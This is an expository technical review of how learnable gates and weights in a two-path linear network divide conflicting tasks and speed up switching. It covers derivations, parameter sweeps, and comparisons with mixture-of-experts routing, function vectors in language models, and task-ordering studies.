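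A low *w̄* does not always mean that a solution is lost. The students *A* + ½*B* and *B* + ½*A* from the earlier example have a *w̄* of only 0.5, but the right gates recover either teacher exactly. The same holds for *A* + 0.9*B* and *B* + 0.9*A*, whose *w̄* is 0.1, although the gates then have to be large and of opposite sign. Nonnegative gates that add up to one cannot form such combinations, so *w̄* is a better guide in networks that use them. If the gates are unrestricted, a researcher who looked only for one student per teacher would miss these combinations.

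Update sizes have a different weakness. The students have 400 numbers between them and the gates have two, and a unit of change in a student does not have the same effect as a unit of change in a gate. The formula for the falling loss gives a fairer comparison because it measures how each kind of change affects the error. The comparison has to cover the whole recovery, since at the moment of the switch the gates account for nearly all of the fall in loss even when both students match the same teacher.

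The strongest evidence for selection in the main experiment is the combination of three findings: each student stays aligned with its own teacher across switches, the gates swap when the task changes, and the weights move little while the loss falls. The alternative explanations for faster recovery account for at most part of this pattern, because growth in scale would not keep the students apart, and gates that only closed would not bring the loss down to 0.1.

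### The control changes two things at once

The control has slower gates and no penalties, so the main experiment cannot show which of these two changes kept it in the forgetful regime. Other runs by Sandbrink and colleagues help to separate their effects.

In their experiments on new combinations of old tasks, the control kept its fast gates but lost the penalties, and it remained forgetful. They used the same kind of control when they compared the network with people. Its time constants were 0.01 for the gates and 0.07 for the weights, and it adapted more slowly after a switch with practice. Removing the penalties is therefore enough to prevent the flexible regime, at least in these settings.

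A further run used the same time constant, 0.016, for gates and weights but kept a penalty on the overall size of the gates. The students still specialised, most clearly when the teachers were perpendicular. This single run of ten blocks is limited evidence, but it agrees with Sandbrink and colleagues' argument about the size of the tasks. The gradient on a gate adds up contributions from every independent direction in which the teacher acts, while the gradient on each part of a student does not. With ten outputs and 20 inputs there are ten such directions, so gates can change faster than students even when their time constants are the same. Gates therefore don't need a separate, shorter time constant in tasks with enough dimensions.

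The equations also show why the penalties matter so much. The task loss depends on a gate and its student only through their product. When gradient descent follows the task loss alone, it therefore keeps the quantity

τ_c*c*ₚ² − τ_w‖*W*ₚ‖²

constant in each path, where ‖*W*ₚ‖² is the sum of the student's squared weights. The gate starts at ½ and the weights start near zero, so from then on

*c*ₚ² ≈ ¼ + (τ_w/τ_c)‖*W*ₚ‖².

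Without penalties, a gate can never fall much below ½, so a path can become silent only if its weights shrink to almost nothing, which erases the solution they held. The control therefore could not have kept a finished solution while its gate was closed, even with faster gates. Sandbrink and colleagues observed that the gates stay open in the forgetful regime. The penalties break the link between a gate and the size of its student, so a gate can close while the weights remain.

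This makes the control a good illustration of overwriting but a poor test of fast gates. A cleaner design would train networks with all four combinations of gate speed (fast or slow) and penalties (with or without), using the same tasks and random starts. In their parameter sweeps, Sandbrink and colleagues varied gate speed and penalty strength separately and found that both affect specialisation.

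### Tests that need no teacher

Alignment, *w̄* and shared learning all require teacher matrices, which do not exist for ordinary tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. When Sandbrink and colleagues added their gates to an image network, they reported its accuracy and the gates' activity, but had no teachers to compare the students with.

In a linear network, one substitute is to compare a student's weights at the ends of different blocks. If the weights are similar after two consecutive blocks, the student has kept its solution across the switch. If they resemble those from two blocks earlier but not those from the block between, the student has followed the active task. This comparison is less reliable in deeper networks, because quite different weights can compute the same function.

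A more direct test is to freeze the weights of both students at the end of a block of task 2, train only the gates, and measure how low the loss on task 1 can go. If the students have specialised, the loss can reach zero. If both students are copies of *B*, every setting of the gates produces a multiple of *B*, and the best multiple for task 1 is zero, which leaves half of the loss at a switch. Two gates cannot encode the 200 numbers in *A*, so any solution that reappears must already have been in the students. The image network in *Sparks of cognitive flexibility* comes close to passing this test, since updates to its small context state restored the right responses with the weights unchanged.

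The test becomes weaker as the part that may change becomes larger. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) applies a version of it to networks that have lost a task, by resetting the final classifier and retraining it on the features that the rest of the network still produces. Good performance shows that these features remain useful for the old task. But a classifier has many weights and can learn a good deal from features that were never trained for the task. The paper acknowledges that being able to read information out of a network does not by itself imply that the network has kept meaningful knowledge of the task. A fair comparison would retrain the same classifier on the features of a network that never learned the task.

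Some of the internal activity of large language models plays a role similar to that of a gate, although these models have no labelled paths. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a function vector, a list of numbers that represents a task inside the model. To obtain it, they showed the model a few worked examples of the task and recorded the activity of its attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. They then gave the model examples with shuffled answers, restored the recorded activity of one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average activity of the ten most influential heads.

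Jiang and colleagues trained models with 7 to 13 billion weights on a series of language tasks, which eroded some of their earlier abilities. They then added the original model's function vector for an old task to the trained model's activity, without further training. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, this raised one set of scores by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

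Subtracting the new task's vector gives stronger evidence than adding a vector from the original model, because the added vector brings back information from before the forgetting. The subtraction supplies no information about the old task, so the recovered ability must come from the trained model itself. The size of the gains from the added vector is less certain, because Jiang and colleagues tried adding it at five layers of the model and reported the best result. The models were also trained on each task only once, so the experiment tests whether an old solution survives, but not whether a model would learn to select it faster each time its task returned.

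## Why do gates and weights trained together divide the tasks between them?

The gated linear network has no rule that assigns students to tasks, but after several task switches, one student has learned *A* and the other *B*. Two short equations explain most of this division.

### Two numbers per student

In each row, two numbers describe nearly everything that matters about student *p*, the amounts *a*ₚ of *A* and *b*ₚ of *B* that it contains. Any remainder that reaches the output is an error in both tasks, so every block reduces it. This remainder decays exponentially, a result Sandbrink and colleagues take from *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* by Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022). That leaves the pair *s*ₚ = (*a*ₚ, *b*ₚ), which is (1, 0) for a perfect copy of *A* and (0, 1) for a perfect copy of *B*.

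The network's output for a row is also a pair, *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂. If the teachers' rows have length 1, the target is (1, 0) in task 1 and (0, 1) in task 2. The error *e* = (*e*₁, *e*₂) is the target minus the output, so *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the amounts of *A* and *B* that the output lacks. A negative value means the output contains too much. The loss is half the squared length of *e*.

Apart from the penalties, gradient descent then follows two rules:

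τ_w d*s*ₚ/d*t* = *c*ₚ*e*  and  τ_c d*c*ₚ/d*t* = *s*ₚ · *e*.

Each student's weights move in the direction of the error, at a speed set by that student's gate. The gate changes according to the overlap between the student and the error, *s*ₚ · *e* = *a*ₚ*e*₁ + *b*ₚ*e*₂. It opens if the student contains what the output lacks and closes if it contains what the output has too much of.

The reduction is exact if the input numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each update is small and averages over many examples. In simulations by Sandbrink and colleagues, the reduced model closely followed the full network's loss, gates and weights. Modeling a single row understates how fast the gates change, because in the full network they respond to all the rows together.

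### Differences that reinforce each other

Subtracting one path's rules from the other's shows how the paths come to differ. Suppose student 1 exceeds student 2 in *A* by the same amount as student 2 exceeds student 1 in *B*. Both differences then equal the specialisation score *w̄*, and the gate separation *c̄* = *c*₁ − *c*₂ changes together with it:

τ_c d*c̄*/d*t* = *w̄*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)  and  τ_w d*w̄*/d*t* = ½*c̄*(*e*₁ − *e*₂).

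The factor *e*₁ − *e*₂ is positive in task 1, where the output lacks *A*, and negative in task 2.

In the equation for the gates, more specialised students make the gates separate faster. For the same error, the gates separate a tenth as fast when *w̄* is 0.1 as when it is 1. In the equation for the students, separated gates send more of each update to one student. If both gates are equally open, both students receive the same update and *w̄* does not change.

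Suppose student 1 contains slightly more of *A* and student 2 slightly more of *B*. During a block of task 1, gate 1 opens further than gate 2, so student 1 learns more of *A* than student 2 does. When task 2 begins, the gates start to reverse, but gate 1 stays more open for a while. Student 1 therefore receives more of the update toward *B*, and *w̄* falls. Once gate 2 is more open, student 2 receives more of that update, and *w̄* rises again. Fast gates shorten the period in which student 1 learns more of *B* than student 2 does.

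The overlap also grows with the size of the students. With the main experiment's random starting weights, *a*ₚ and *b*ₚ are typically around 0.002. The gate of a student that small changes several hundred times more slowly than the gate of a full copy of a teacher would. Gates therefore contribute little to adaptation in the first blocks and much more later, which is why switching gets faster with practice.

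### How much time selection saves

The two rules also show how much faster a network can adapt by changing gates than by changing weights. Suppose τ_c = 0.1 and τ_w = 1, there are no penalties, and the task switches from 1 to 2 when the network has solved task 1. Immediately after the switch, the error is (−1, 1) and the loss is 1.

If the students are perfectly specialised and only the gates change, the output is simply (*c*₁, *c*₂). Gate 1 closes as e^(−*t*/τ_c), and gate 2 opens as 1 − e^(−*t*/τ_c). Both parts of the error shrink by the factor e^(−*t*/τ_c), so the loss is

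e^(−2*t*/τ_c),

which reaches 0.1 at *t* = 0.115. The gates add up to one throughout and neither is negative, so including the penalties would change nothing.

If instead both students are copies of *A*, both gates are frozen at ½ and only the weights change, each student moves at half speed. The error shrinks by the factor e^(−*t*/2τ_w), so the loss is

e^(−*t*/τ_w),

which reaches 0.1 at *t* = 2.30.

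Selection is 20 times faster. The time constants account for a factor of ten, and the half-open gates account for the other factor of two by slowing the weights down. A gate scales both the update that its student receives and the student's effect on the output, so the weights' total effect is proportional to *c*₁² + *c*₂². This sum is ½ for two half-open gates and 1 for one open and one closed gate. With gates frozen at 1 and 0, the weights alone would need 1.15. Sandbrink and colleagues point out that separated gates therefore speed up adaptation even when the weights have to do the adapting.

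### How a closing gate protects its student

Immediately after the switch to task 2, the update begins to overwrite the solution for task 1. Student 1 is (1, 0) and its gate is fully open, so it receives the whole error, which pushes it away from *A* and toward *B*. Student 2, which already holds *B*, receives none of the error because its gate is closed. If the gates stayed where they were, student 1 would become a second copy of *B*.

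But the same error closes gate 1, because the overlap of (1, 0) with (−1, 1) is −1. As long as the students barely change, gate 1 and the error both shrink as e^(−*t*/τ_c), so the update to student 1 shrinks as e^(−2*t*/τ_c). Over the block, these updates move each of student 1's two numbers by τ_c/(2τ_w), which is 0.05 in the example, so it ends near (0.95, 0.05) instead of (0, 1). Once the error is gone, neither student changes any further, however long the block lasts.

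Protection improves with training. If a student contained only half of *A*, (0.5, 0), its gate would initially close half as fast as that of a student containing all of *A*, exposing it to the wrong task for longer. Sandbrink and colleagues find the same effect when they expand the weight update over a short time after the switch. The leading term is the harmful update to the wrong student. The next term opposes it, through both the closing gate and the falling error, and grows as the student comes to account for more of the error.

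A network can avoid the harmful push by setting the gates before it trains the weights. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (Njupoun, Richards and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in nonlinear networks with several subnetworks in each layer. The method fits the gates to one set of examples while the weights are fixed, then updates the weights on other examples while the gates are fixed. If the examples give too little evidence for opening a gate, the fit sets it to exactly zero, and the units behind it take no part in learning. In Sandbrink and colleagues' network, gates and weights change at the same time, so protection is never complete, but the network needs no separate phase for choosing the gates.

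### An exact relation between gates and students

The equations for *w̄* and *c̄* share the factor *e*₁ − *e*₂. Dividing one by the other removes it, along with time, and leaves

τ_c *c̄* d*c̄* = 2τ_w *w̄* d*w̄*.

Integrating both sides shows that τ_c*c̄*² − 2τ_w*w̄*² stays constant. If the block starts with complete specialisation and complete gate separation, *w̄* = *c̄* = 1, then

*w̄* = √(1 − (τ_c/2τ_w)(1 − *c̄*²)).

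Specialisation is lowest when the gates cross, at *c̄* = 0. It falls only to 0.994 with the main experiment's time constants (0.03 and 1.3), but to 0.707 with equal time constants. Because the formula contains only the square of *c̄*, the students lose specialisation in the first half of the gate change and regain it in the second.

The formula assumes that the two students remain equally specialised, which holds if the two parts of the error stay equal and opposite. A strong penalty on the sum of the gates keeps the two parts equal and opposite. While both gates are positive, this penalty pushes both gates equally, so it cancels out of *c̄*. Sandbrink and colleagues simulated a switch starting from full specialisation, using five gate time constants between 0.1 and 1, and the formula closely matched the simulated paths.

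The formula leaves out movement that the two students share. In the example with τ_c = 0.1, student 2 also moves by 0.05 in each number, from (0, 1) to about (−0.05, 1.05). Since both students have moved toward *B* by the same amount, their difference is unchanged and *w̄* is back near 1. The error reverses at the next switch, and both students drift back.

The table shows this drift for three ratios of the time constants. The calculation uses the reduced model with gates that always add up to one, and the block of task 2 lasts until the error disappears.

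| τ_c/τ_w | *w̄* when the gates cross | Student 1 after the block | Student 2 after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 (main experiment) | 0.994 | (0.99, 0.01) | (−0.01, 1.01) |
| 0.1 (speed example) | 0.975 | (0.95, 0.05) | (−0.05, 1.05) |
| 1 | 0.707 | (0.46, 0.54) | (−0.27, 1.27) |

With equal time constants, student 1, which began as a copy of *A*, contains more of *B* than of *A* by the end of the block, even though *w̄* is 0.73, a value that suggests moderate specialisation. The gates end at 0.37 and 0.63, short of a full swap, because the weights removed the error first. Sandbrink and colleagues note that learning outside the specialisation measure becomes more important as the gates get faster. Its share of the remaining weight change does grow, since the loss of *w̄* almost vanishes by the end of the block, but the drift itself becomes smaller.

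### What starts the division

These calculations begin with students that have already specialised. Two identical students with equal gates would never specialise, because the rules would always give both paths the same updates. In the main experiment, the paths differ at first only in their random starting weights.

A small difference between the students can grow because the gates respond to it. Sandbrink and colleagues estimate the growth early in training by assuming that the gates are equal at the start of each block. Under this assumption, the difference grows in proportion to its current size, so it stays at zero if it starts there. Which student comes to match which teacher depends on chance. The random differences may favour one assignment in some rows and the opposite assignment in others, but all the rows of a student share one gate. The gate adds up their overlaps and pushes every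 row toward the same assignment, so the whole student comes to match one teacher.

Theories of other gated networks also have to explain how the first difference arises. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses networks in which a router distributes inputs among subnetworks called experts. Its model of how the router becomes unbalanced applies only once the experts already differ slightly. It also assumes how the experts respond to the router instead of deriving this from training the two together.

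The penalties allow specialisation but do not force it. They are zero for every pair of nonnegative gates that add up to one, so only the task loss can favour one of these pairs over another. It favours none of them if the students are identical, because every pair then produces the same output, but if the students are specialised, only one pair solves the current task. The penalty on the sum does make the gates compete, since once they add up to one, one gate can grow without being penalised only if the other shrinks.

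Limits on the gates are nevertheless essential to the division. While both gates are positive, the quantity

τ_c*c̄*² − τ_w|*s*₁ − *s*₂|²

is constant, where |*s*₁ − *s*₂| is the distance between the students. This is the general form of the exact relation, and it does not require the students to be equally specialised. At the start of training, the gates are equal and the students nearly so, which makes the quantity almost zero. If the gates stayed positive and added up to one, *c̄* could never exceed 1, and the distance between the students could never exceed √(τ_c/τ_w). With the main experiment's time constants that is 0.15, whereas perfectly specialised students are 1.41 apart.

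The students can get further apart only when a gate reaches a limit. Suppose gate 2 falls to zero during a block of task 1. The penalty on negative gates holds it near zero, so the gates stop separating. Student 1 continues to learn *A* through its open gate while student 2 stops changing, and the distance between them grows beyond the earlier maximum. When task 2 begins, the error closes gate 1. The sum of the gates drops below one, and the penalty on the sum pushes gate 2 open. Student 2 has still learned almost nothing, so it can learn *B* without losing anything.

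Without any limit on the gates, two blocks with equal and opposite errors would largely undo each other, because the gate difference left over from the first block would divide the second block's updates between the students in the reverse proportion. Sandbrink and colleagues' estimate of early growth avoids this problem only by resetting the gates at each switch. Limiting the gates' overall size can also keep the second block from undoing the first. This fits the run in which the students specialised with a size penalty but no penalty on negative gates.

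### Theories with fixed gates or no gates

The reduction to a few numbers follows a method that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) introduced in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in sequence. They described training in terms of the data's singular vectors, which come in pairs of one input direction and one output direction. A network can learn each pair independently of the others, and each pair has a singular value that measures its strength. Even without gates, these networks can make almost no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Sandbrink and colleagues use the teachers' singular vectors in their main derivation and show that the teachers' rows work equally well when matching rows are perpendicular.

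*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) added gates to this theory but specified them in advance for every input, as part of the data. The gates then affect learning only by determining which examples each path receives, so the rest of the calculation resembles that for an ordinary deep linear network. Gates also let these networks solve problems that no linear network can, such as exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with four paths, each open for one of the four possible inputs, learned exclusive-or almost as fast as a standard nonlinear network.

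Their analysis predicts that shared paths will dominate because they learn faster. In their main task, a network must carry information from any of several input groups to any of several output groups, using the same mapping each time. A path that serves many combinations trains on more examples than one that serves a single combination, so it learns faster. Once training covered about 40% of the combinations, the shared path reliably dominated, and the network could handle combinations it had never trained on.

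Sandbrink and colleagues' network divides its tasks instead, but the two results are compatible. Every combination in the routing task uses the same mapping, so one shared path works for all of them. *A* and *B* conflict, so a single path used for both could learn only a compromise. Saxe and colleagues say that their analysis provides no mechanism for selecting the gates. Sandbrink and colleagues provide one for a simple case by making the gates learnable.

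Specialised paths can also develop without gates or alternating tasks. In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) trained networks with parallel paths on a single set of data. They define a feature of the data as one of its pairs of singular vectors, and the paths' contributions to a feature have to add up to its singular value. Sandbrink and colleagues borrowed the step of dividing one update equation by another from this paper.

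In Shi and colleagues' simulations, paths with two layers of weights divided each feature roughly evenly, while in paths with seven layers, each of the strongest features ended up mostly in one path. This happens because a path's contribution is the product of its layers, so progress in one layer speeds up learning in the others, and deeper paths amplify a head start more. The path that learned most of a feature varied with the random starting weights. In their idealised limit of infinitely wide networks, the random differences disappear and the paths share every feature evenly at any depth.

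A gate and its student are two factors, so the closest comparison is the two-layer case, where Shi and colleagues found little specialisation. This suggests that depth alone would not divide the tasks in Sandbrink and colleagues' network. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave the network four paths for two tasks, it spread each task over several paths. Redundant paths became inactive only after the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

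All of these derivations treat training as continuous, which can give the wrong prediction when the steps are large. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a network with two paths of 20 layers each. With small steps, one path took over a feature, as Shi and colleagues' theory predicts. With larger steps, one path again dominated at first, but that solution was too sensitive to small weight changes for training to settle there. The weights began to oscillate, which moved part of the feature back to the other path. Kim and Lee's formula implies that sharing a feature between paths reduces this sensitivity only when the paths have more than two layers. The result therefore mainly concerns deeper versions of the gated network, especially since Sandbrink and colleagues used small steps in their simulations.

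The rule that sets the gates also matters. Many mixture-of-experts models use a softmax, a function that turns the router's scores into positive shares that add up to one. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) studied routers and experts that learn together from a single target. If the experts learn slowly, the router changes over any fixed period in nearly the same way as it would with frozen experts, which supports the approximation behind the speed example.

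But a nearly closed softmax gate is slow to reopen, because it responds less to the error when its share is smaller. For two experts, Xu and colleagues show that the reopening time grows in inverse proportion to the starting share, even when giving the suppressed expert a larger share would consistently reduce the error. An expert with a share of 0.001 takes about ten times as long to recover as one with a share of 0.01. If gradient descent adjusts the shares directly and keeps them within their limits, the reopening time stays bounded however small the share is. Sandbrink and colleagues' gates behave more like this. Their update rule, *s*ₚ · *e*, does not contain the gate's own value, so a closed gate can start to reopen at full speed as soon as using its student would reduce the error.

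## Which training conditions favour fast switching?

The feedback between gates and students can divide two tasks between two paths, but only under some training conditions. Sandbrink and colleagues mapped those conditions with two parameter sweeps of the gated linear network, varying block length together with either the learning rate of the gates or the strength of the penalties.

Both sweeps used two tasks, two paths and ten random starts for each setting. The total amount of training was fixed at the equivalent of seven blocks of length 1, so runs with shorter blocks went through more switches. Without this control, a benefit of longer blocks could have come from more training.

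Sandbrink and colleagues used total alignment as their outcome measure. They matched each student to a teacher, joined the students into one long list of numbers, did the same with the teachers, and took the cosine between the two. Perfect specialisation scores 1. Two copies of the same teacher score 0.5 and two copies of the average of *A* and *B* score 0.71, though neither pair of students has specialised at all, so only scores well above 0.71 are clear evidence of specialisation. Total alignment describes the students at the end of training, so the sweeps show which training conditions produce stored solutions, and one has to infer from this which conditions make switching fast.

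All three conditions mattered. Students specialised when the gates were fast enough, the penalties strong enough and the blocks long enough.

### Do the gates need a higher learning rate?

In their conclusion, Sandbrink and colleagues list different learning rates for gates and weights among the necessary constraints. Their own analysis supports a weaker condition, since a gate adds up contributions from every independent direction in which the teacher acts. For a path that trains alone, this makes the gate change at a rate proportional to

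Σ(*s*\*ₐ*s*ₐ − *s*ₐ²), summed over the singular values *a*,

where *s*\*ₐ is a singular value of the teacher and *s*ₐ the matching one of the student. Each term stays about the same size as the network grows, provided that inputs and outputs keep their scale. The gates' advantage therefore depends on the teacher's rank, which is its number of nonzero singular values. A teacher of rank one gives them no advantage, however large its matrix.

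The exact relation between gates and students gives a rough estimate of this effect. If ten rows of length 1 change in step, the network behaves like a single row whose gates are ten times faster. With equal time constants, specialisation then falls only to 0.975 when the gates cross, instead of 0.707.

Multiplying the ratio of the time constants by the number of output rows gives a crude measure of how much faster the gates really are. The table gives this measure for four experiments in which the students specialised or switching sped up with practice. All four kept a penalty on gate size.

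| Experiment | Weight time constant ÷ gate time constant | Output rows | Product | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 43 | 10 | 430 | 10 |
| Comparison with people | 7 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Tasks built from shared teachers | 1.7 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Teachers at different angles | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The run with equal time constants had only one random start, but the experiment with shared teachers had ten, and its gates had less than twice the learning rate of its weights. Gates therefore don't need a separate, much higher learning rate for tasks of this size. They may still need to respond to errors faster than the students do, since they did so in all four experiments. The sweep is the best evidence that speed itself matters, because it varied gate speed without removing the penalties.

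### Penalty strength

The penalty sweep fixed the learning rate of the gates at 20 times that of the weights. It scaled both penalties together, keeping the size penalty (on the sum of the gates) 2.5 times as strong as the penalty on negative gates, so it cannot show which penalty the network needs. In the experiment with teachers at different angles, the size penalty alone was enough.

Switching between specialised students incurs no penalty, so even very strong penalties should not slow it down. The form of the size penalty matters more when a task needs several open gates. Penalising the sum of the gates' sizes favours few open gates, so Sandbrink and colleagues used the square root of the summed squares in their more flexible architectures. Both forms promoted specialisation in their experiments.

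### Why longer blocks help

The block-length result is surprising because each block of task 2 lasts as long as the block of task 1 before it and pushes the weights in the opposite direction, so one might expect it to undo the earlier block's effect.

The explanation by Sandbrink and colleagues concerns early training, when the students barely differ. Let δ = *s*₁ − *s*₂ be the difference between the students, and *e* the error. Without penalties, subtracting one path's learning rules from the other's gives

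τ_w dδ/d*t* = *c̄e*  and  τ_c d*c̄*/d*t* = δ · *e*.

Suppose the gates are equal when a block begins, so that *c̄* = 0. Both students then receive the same update, and δ stays the same at first. Meanwhile the gates respond to the small difference between the students, and after a time *t* they have separated by about (δ · *e*)*t*/τ_c. From then on, one student receives more of each update than the other. Adding up this imbalance over a block of length *T* changes δ by

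(δ · *e*) *e* *T*² / (2τ_cτ_w).

The error *e* appears twice in this expression. A task switch reverses its sign, but the two minus signs cancel, so the task 2 block changes δ in the same direction as the task 1 block. First-order changes, which are proportional to *T*, contain the error only once, so they reverse at each switch and cancel over a pair of blocks. One such change is the movement that both students share toward whichever teacher is active.

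The factor *T*² makes long blocks more efficient. Doubling the block length quadruples the change in δ per block but halves the number of blocks, so the same amount of training changes δ twice as much. If each short block increases δ by 0.5%, ten of them add about 5%, while five blocks of twice the length add 2% each, or about 10%. The gap widens with more training because the growth compounds. Over 400 short blocks, δ grows about 7-fold, compared with about 53-fold over 200 blocks of twice the length.

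Sandbrink and colleagues compare the students to particles sliding through a landscape. Averaged over many blocks, the landscape has a ridge where the students are equal and a valley on each side, one for each way of assigning students to teachers. Longer blocks make the slopes steeper.

The approximation holds only if blocks are much shorter than the gates' time constant. In the experiments they are much longer, lasting 33 time constants in the main experiment and 200 at the standard settings of the sweep. Sandbrink and colleagues expect the formula to give the right mechanism but not the right numbers.

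It also treats the error as nearly constant within a block. But in the sweep, the weights alone would remove 99% of the error in a block of length 1, even with both gates half open, and training has almost no effect after that. The benefit of longer blocks must therefore level off. It must also reverse eventually, because a single block that took up all the training would never include the second task.

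The assumption that the gates are equal at the start of every block is more serious, because without it the students can separate only if a gate reaches a limit. Long blocks may therefore also help by giving a gate time to reach zero. The gates respond slowly early in training, so a short block may end before any of them gets there. This would explain the benefit even where the formula fails, but the sweep does not distinguish between the two explanations.

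### More paths than tasks

A network with fewer paths than tasks can't store a solution for each task. For example, a network with two students and two gates can only produce combinations of two matrices, so if it has three perpendicular teachers, it has to relearn something whenever the task it hasn't stored returns.

Having more paths than tasks causes less trouble. With four paths for two tasks, the network used several paths for each task. When Sandbrink and colleagues penalised the squared weights, the paths that happened to be closest to the teachers specialised, and the gates of the others decayed to zero.

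This penalty favours one path per task. A single path with a gate of 1 can produce *A* with a student equal to *A*. Two paths with gates of ½ must each contain a full copy of *A*, so their squared weights add up to twice as much. Without a weight penalty, both arrangements are equally good.

Splitting a task between paths doesn't necessarily slow down switching. Suppose two students hold *A*, two hold *B*, and each task uses two half-open gates. After a switch, two gates respond to each part of the error, so the output initially changes twice as fast as it would with one path per task. The weight penalty makes it easier to see how the paths divide the tasks, but this calculation gives no reason to think the penalty makes the network more flexible.

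The experiment provides limited evidence. Each version was run from a single random start, and the version without the weight penalty also had gate penalties almost three times as strong, so the weight penalty was not the only difference.

### Similar tasks

When Sandbrink and colleagues reduced the angle between the teachers from 90 degrees, specialisation declined gradually. The block-length formula may explain why. For teachers of equal size whose rows have a cosine of ρ, the squared error just after a switch and the effect of each block on the difference between the students are both proportional to 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a block separates the students half as much as it would with perpendicular teachers.

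The effect of similarity on switching speed is harder to determine in this experiment, because Sandbrink and colleagues measured speed by the loss after a switch. When the teachers are similar, that loss starts smaller even if the network adapts no faster.

In the experiment with shared teachers, the tasks were *A* + *B*, *A* + *C* and *B* + *C*, so each pair of tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each student came to match one of the teachers *A*, *B* and *C*, and the gates combined two students at a time, although three students that each copied one task would also have solved all three. Students can therefore still specialise when tasks overlap, but the overlap can change what they specialise in.

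Task similarity made little difference to the speed of switching in a test on images. Sandbrink and colleagues added gated paths to an image network and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of ten kinds of clothing. The network alternated between the standard labels and a rearranged set. Two of the ten kinds kept their label in one version of the test, and five did in the other. Switching became similarly fast in both versions, although baseline accuracy was higher when the tasks shared more labels.

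### Learning from one example at a time

Each update in the main experiment averages gradients across 200 examples, and each block contains 1,000 updates. Sandbrink and colleagues also trained the network on one example per update, with only 50 updates per block. Gradients from single examples are noisy, so they averaged the results of many runs. The network still adapted within a few examples after a switch.

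Relearning a teacher from scratch would take at least 20 examples, because it contains 200 numbers and each example supplies ten. Setting two gates requires only two numbers, which one example can in principle determine if the network has already learned both solutions. However, the gates in this test had 100 times the learning rate of the weights, so the test doesn't show whether one example would be enough with slower gates.

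### Ordinary networks do better with rapid alternation

Sandbrink and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their model is the first simple neural network that benefits from longer blocks. Most networks benefit from shorter blocks.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, compared nine schedules for training two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, on pairs of digit tasks. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on the task in each pair that the model did worse on, averaged over three runs.

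| Schedule | DistilGPT-2 (sorting, modular addition) | GPT-2 (reversing, sorting) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both tasks' gradients | 0.656 | 0.938 |
| Alternating tasks | 0.677 | 0.779 |
| Mixed examples | 0.406 | 0.836 |
| First task, then second | 0.000 | 0.068 |
| Second task, then first | 0.208 | 0.018 |

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko link the failure of the sequential schedules to a drift in which weight changes improve performance on a task. They tracked the main directions of a task's gradients as a small transformer recovered a forgotten task. After 100 steps, the overlap with the original directions had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. A model that returns to a task after a long absence would therefore have to recover it along different directions.

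These scores measure retention at the end of training, not how fast a network switches. Even a perfectly specialised gated network would fail at task 1 right after a block of task 2. The sequential schedules also switched tasks only once, so the experiment can't show whether recovery would speed up if the first task kept returning.

In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on four tasks in turn. In the Go task, the network has to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, and in the Anti task the weaker one. Delay Go and Delay Anti add a waiting period before the response. Each task lasted 200 epochs, or rounds of training, and the whole sequence of tasks repeated ten times, with five random starts.

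Performance was worse in the grouped order (Go, Delay Go, Anti, Delay Anti) than in the alternating order (Go, Anti, Delay Go, Delay Anti). In the grouped order, the network trains for 400 epochs on choosing the stronger signal, then for 400 on choosing the weaker one. In the alternating order, the rule reverses every 200 epochs. The grouped order therefore keeps each rule in place for twice as long, with the same total training, but longer blocks gave better results in the same comparison with the gated network. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on two similar tasks in a row pushes the network into a narrow region of solutions, from which it adapts poorly to the opposite rule.

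Most theoretical work on networks without gates supports training dissimilar tasks one after another. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived the average final error of a linear network that learns each task once. In an example with seven tasks, making the first two more alike raises the final error, while making the first and last more alike lowers it. Their ordering rules also improved results on three image datasets. A second rule, to train the least typical tasks first, worked best when the tasks were strongly correlated on average. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) also reports benefits from moving between dissimilar tasks.

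By contrast, *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that in a sequence of two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, forgetting increased as the similar tasks were placed further apart. The best order therefore appears to depend on the setting.

### Do compatible tasks explain the difference?

The tasks in the two 2026 training studies were largely compatible. Go and Anti require opposite responses to the same signals, but Wang and colleagues gave the network an input that identified the rule on every trial. GPT-2 scored 0.938 on its worse task when trained on the sum of both tasks' gradients, so one set of adapter weights can work well for both. The gated network's tasks conflict, and it receives no cue to identify the current task.

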